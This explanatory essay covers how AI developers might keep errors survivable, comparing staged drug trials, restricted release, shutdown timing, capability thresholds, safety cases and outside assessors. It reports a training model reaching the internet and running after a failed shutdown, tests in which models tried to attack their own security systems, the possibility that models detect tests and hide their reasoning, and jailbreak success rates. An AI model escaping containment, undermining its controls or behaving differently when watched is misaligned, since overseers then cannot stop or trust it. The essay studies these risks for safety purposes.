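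The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone name their "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction they would accept from AI. His own is 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI could protect people from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but says his is well below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. Many people would dispute that estimate, but he answers that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small.

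He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time, because the risk adds up over successive models from every company. Aaronson's 2 per cent makes sense only as a limit on the total risk from all of them, and no company can know how much of that limit the others have already used.

Even a small risk raises the question of who agreed to it. Doctors need a patient's informed consent. If everyone in the world had the same right to refuse AI, one person could stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. But Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole world the way a passenger can get out of a taxi.

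Häggström concludes that consent has to be collective, given by voters who know a good deal about the risks, in elections where AI is a central issue. He points out that AI would transform work and society even if everything went well, so people have a claim to be asked whatever the chance of catastrophe. Delay would also harm people who had not chosen it, such as patients waiting for a cure, and they would have the same claim. Häggström writes that polls in Western countries suggest most people want to slow the race to superintelligence, but as of August 2025 he saw neither such elections nor voters that well informed.

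## How can errors be kept small enough to learn from?

Societies have often managed dangerous technologies without banning them or waiting for a disaster. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Ordinary trial and error was too risky in these cases, because one error could do enormous harm and the effects might take years to appear. Morone and Woodhouse favoured guarding against the worst failures first and then learning from smaller ones.

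Genetic engineering is a good example. In 1974 biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health banned some experiments and allowed others only behind barriers, which were stricter for experiments suspected to be more dangerous. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so even if the fears had been right, the first microbe to escape would probably have died. The feared outbreaks never came, and the agency relaxed its rules from 1978 as evidence built up.

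Nuclear engineers put strong containment buildings around American power reactors. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and engineers learned a lot from the accident. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building.

Morone and Woodhouse took their cases from a country that had survived, so the cases can't show how often the strategy fails. It also helped that people could name the worst outcome in advance, such as an escaped microbe or a melted core, whereas AI developers have a longer and vaguer list of outcomes to guard against.

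### How drug trials limit harm

Drug companies use a similar strategy when they test a medicine on people, starting with a small group and moving to a larger one only if the results are good enough. The group sizes and times below are typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration. The last column applies the rule of three to the largest group in each phase, assuming 300 people for phase 2.

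| Phase | People | Length | Side effect that could still go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 3 in 100 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Up to two years | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose a drug badly harms one person in 100. A first phase with 50 people has about a 40 per cent chance of revealing this, and a second with 300 people has about a 95 per cent chance. Even if the company finds out only at the end of the second phase, the drug will have harmed three or four people on average, compared with 10,000 if a million patients had taken it at once. The phases reduce the number of people who take the drug before anyone knows about the danger, although the risk to each person who takes it stays the same.

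Each step also has to last long enough for harm to appear. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy men doses of an experimental antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six men suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. By the time the first man reacted, the researchers had already dosed the others. If they had waited a day after the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

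Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for AI. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so a trial with 50 volunteers can't harm many more than 50 people. An AI agent can harm people who have never used it. It could also behave differently because it is in a trial, which a drug can't do.

### Giving a few people access first

AI companies expose a smaller share of people to a model's errors by releasing it to selected users first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both doing this by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

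In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and gave different groups access to different abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the public would get the model with strict safeguards, while a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities. People who defend computer systems would get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

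The safeguards include training the model to refuse. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the attacker would more likely than not succeed within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also uses filters and looks for suspicious behaviour across several conversations.

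Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that these precautions might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Some of the people affected would be defenders trying to fix the flaws that attackers look for.

Restricted release works best when harm grows with the number of users. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI. Trusted testers are also a poor sample of the people who will use a model later. If they do no harm with it for a month, the developer has learned little about what criminals would do. Starting with few users also only briefly delays a harm that doubles every day.

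### Stopping a system in time

Developers can correct errors faster by making it easy to stop a system or go back to an older version. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

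Somebody has to notice the problem and give the order first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. So an hour could pass before the 35 seconds began. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered.

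The last step can fail, as it did in September. A model in training found a way onto the internet, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A shutdown within 35 seconds of the alarm would have stopped it in about a tenth of the time.

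OpenAI's November safeguards again include an automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet. Engineers can test whether it works by staging false emergencies and measuring the delay. They can also design it to stop the run whenever the shutdown system stops responding, so that a broken safeguard interrupts training instead of allowing a disaster.

Going back to an older model does not restore stolen files or recall published weights. If hospitals rely on the newer model, switching it off may also do more immediate harm than the fault itself.

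### Thresholds that trigger a halt

Restricted release and rollback limit the damage from a trial that goes wrong. Capability thresholds are meant to make the trial itself less dangerous by requiring stronger safeguards as systems become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found the same basic plan in the early policies of three companies. Under that plan, developers test for dangerous abilities during training, before release and afterwards, and stop if their safeguards are inadequate for the abilities they find.

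The three companies have since applied the plan differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, has "High" and "Critical" levels for abilities such as hacking. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, and in September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of AI. Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if safeguards fell behind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals continued.

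Astra has been the hardest test of OpenAI's framework so far. The framework classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

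By then OpenAI had already paused some work because of the Hugging Face attack, so the two sets of pauses overlap.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or resumed |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one |
| Also after the attack, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra |
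| 7 August | Announced a pause in internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| By 26 September | Paused reinforcement learning again after a model reached the internet |

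This is decent evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delays.

It also shows how late a threshold can take effect. OpenAI learned what Astra could do only after training it, so its staff had to contain a possibly Critical model while they worked out whether it was Critical. Testing more often during training would catch such a model earlier and make each step between tests smaller. But new software around a model can still change what it can do after testing, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

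The more basic objection is that the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 it was still defining some of its stricter rules. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement about Astra, it concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. That decision may have been right, but the company had a valuable product to release when it made it.

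OpenAI did have evidence that Astra was better behaved. It built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. But the rule of three applies to these tests too, and Astra may have detected that it was being tested.

Some people at OpenAI accept that companies shouldn't judge themselves. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wants the three companies' frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. OpenAI has also called on governments to set shared rules for when development should slow or stop.

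### Work that never reaches a release gate

Drug regulators can require a trial before a company sells a medicine, because almost all the danger comes from people taking it. A similar rule for AI would miss dangers that arise in training or internal use. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help companies agree on better practices but is not trying to make them compulsory.

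OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and European Union law, still focuses mainly on released models. It covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as going beyond these legal requirements.

OpenAI has responded by adding internal controls. Before the Hugging Face attack, it focused on the internal work it thought riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. This closes an obvious gap, but outsiders still have to trust the company to apply the rule when a deadline is close.

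### Arguing for safety in advance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is meant to make a trial less hazardous by having developers look for mistakes in their reasoning before the trial begins. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use it to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests that it could also guide decisions about internal use.

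Four claims that Apollo Research agreed to examine at OpenAI in November give an idea of what such an argument might contain. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and it describes the project in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In short, the claims are:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its own controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
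3. It has not tried to do so during internal use.
4. Its reasoning would give it away if it did.

The four claims could fail together, so they may offer less protection than four independent layers would. If a model had learned to recognise tests and hide its reasoning, the second, third and fourth claims might all appear true. Good evidence for the first would then matter a great deal, because it comes from examining the model's training rather than from observing its behaviour.

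The chance that a safety case is wrong also limits how much safety it can establish. Suppose the estimated risk of ruin is one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. The developer would have to make the argument more reliable, because making the calculation more precise would hardly help.

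Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety engineering, doubts that anyone knows how to do this for advanced AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers first decide what belongs to the system and what to its surroundings, then specify the conditions in which it will operate. Both steps are manageable for a railway signal. But an AI agent can write new programs and recruit other agents, so it is hard to say where the system ends, and a general-purpose assistant has no short list of operating conditions. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI raises unsolved scientific questions, which researchers already study in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason.

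OpenAI partly agrees. In its September training guidelines, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines cover technical safeguards and how staff run the training and investigate misbehaviour.

The missing theory is a bigger problem for some claims than for others. Showing that a model has no harmful goals may need a science that does not exist yet, while showing that it can't reach the internet from a particular laboratory needs ordinary security engineering. The September escape suggests that even this is difficult, but developers can still build fairly strong cases for small, well-contained trials, and the case is weakest for a critical try.

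### Letting outsiders look

Outside assessors may find faults that the developer has missed, which lowers the hazard. They also reduce the correlation between errors in the model and errors in its tests, because a developer that designs both may make the same mistake in each.

How much outside evaluators can find depends on what the company shows them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR had deeper access for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

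In November OpenAI went further and invited assessors to work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, and Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests work.

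The terms of the Transluce project show what such an assessor can and can't do. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group takes no payment from OpenAI, controls its own report and will publish which requests for access the company refused. But OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on any extra access and can ask for confidential information to be removed. Transluce also may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, even though no release gate covers those models. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

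Many safety researchers found this disappointing. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and in their view the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but thought it had chosen credible partners and deserved some credit for acting voluntarily. That seems fair. The assessors can examine an unusual amount and can tell the public when a restriction weakens their conclusions, but they cannot stop a training run.

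### Reporting what went wrong

Even a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one in four chance of revealing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Doctors therefore keep reporting suspected side effects after a drug is on sale, but a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir found that typically more than 90 per cent went unreported.

Incident reports from AI companies could help other companies correct errors faster. If one developer finds that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, the others can check their own environments before their agents escape too. Reports also reveal correlations that no company can see alone, such as the single issue behind the breaches during Irregular's tests.

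California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives large developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Correction time is measured from the start of the harm, so a company could meet every deadline and still take months to correct a fault it was slow to notice. Companies may also report fewer incidents if regulators punish every disclosure.

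Publishing too early is also risky, as the PHP leak showed. Under OpenAI's principles, outside assessors should allow time for the problems they find to be fixed before publishing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Reporting the problems confidentially to other developers and a regulator would let them start repairs sooner without showing attackers where to look.

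### When rivals carry on

All these practices take time or money, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios. By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying a training run too. This is modest evidence that rivals don't always speed up when one company holds back, but the pauses lasted weeks, and neither company had stopped developing more capable models.

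Pachocki has proposed that the companies agree on limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes his essay of 22 November, in which he suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity. This is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

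A model that always gives the correct piece a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, and they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Since perplexity can't be less than 1, these figures must be on another scale, probably a logarithmic one. Pachocki proposes that companies not go beyond an agreed score until they understand their models better and have better ways to monitor them.

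A shared limit would control the size of the steps that every company takes, which no company can do alone. Perplexity is a useful measure for this because it changes fairly smoothly and developers can calculate it before they train a model to act as an agent. But reinforcement learning and better software can later make a model far more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and still produce a large jump in capability. Pachocki wants other measurements too, probably partly for this sort of reason. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure that none of the models had been trained on it.

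OpenAI adopted much of this plan in its proposal of 30 November. It argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that companies should keep building smarter AI. The first safety check would cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not set the first threshold or specify what evidence would be enough to pass it, so two companies could both accept the limit and disagree about whether either had reached it.

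OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. This applies iterative deployment to regulation, which is sensible for rules whose failures people can survive. But a limit meant to prevent a critical try, where people might not survive a failure, has to be strict enough from the start.
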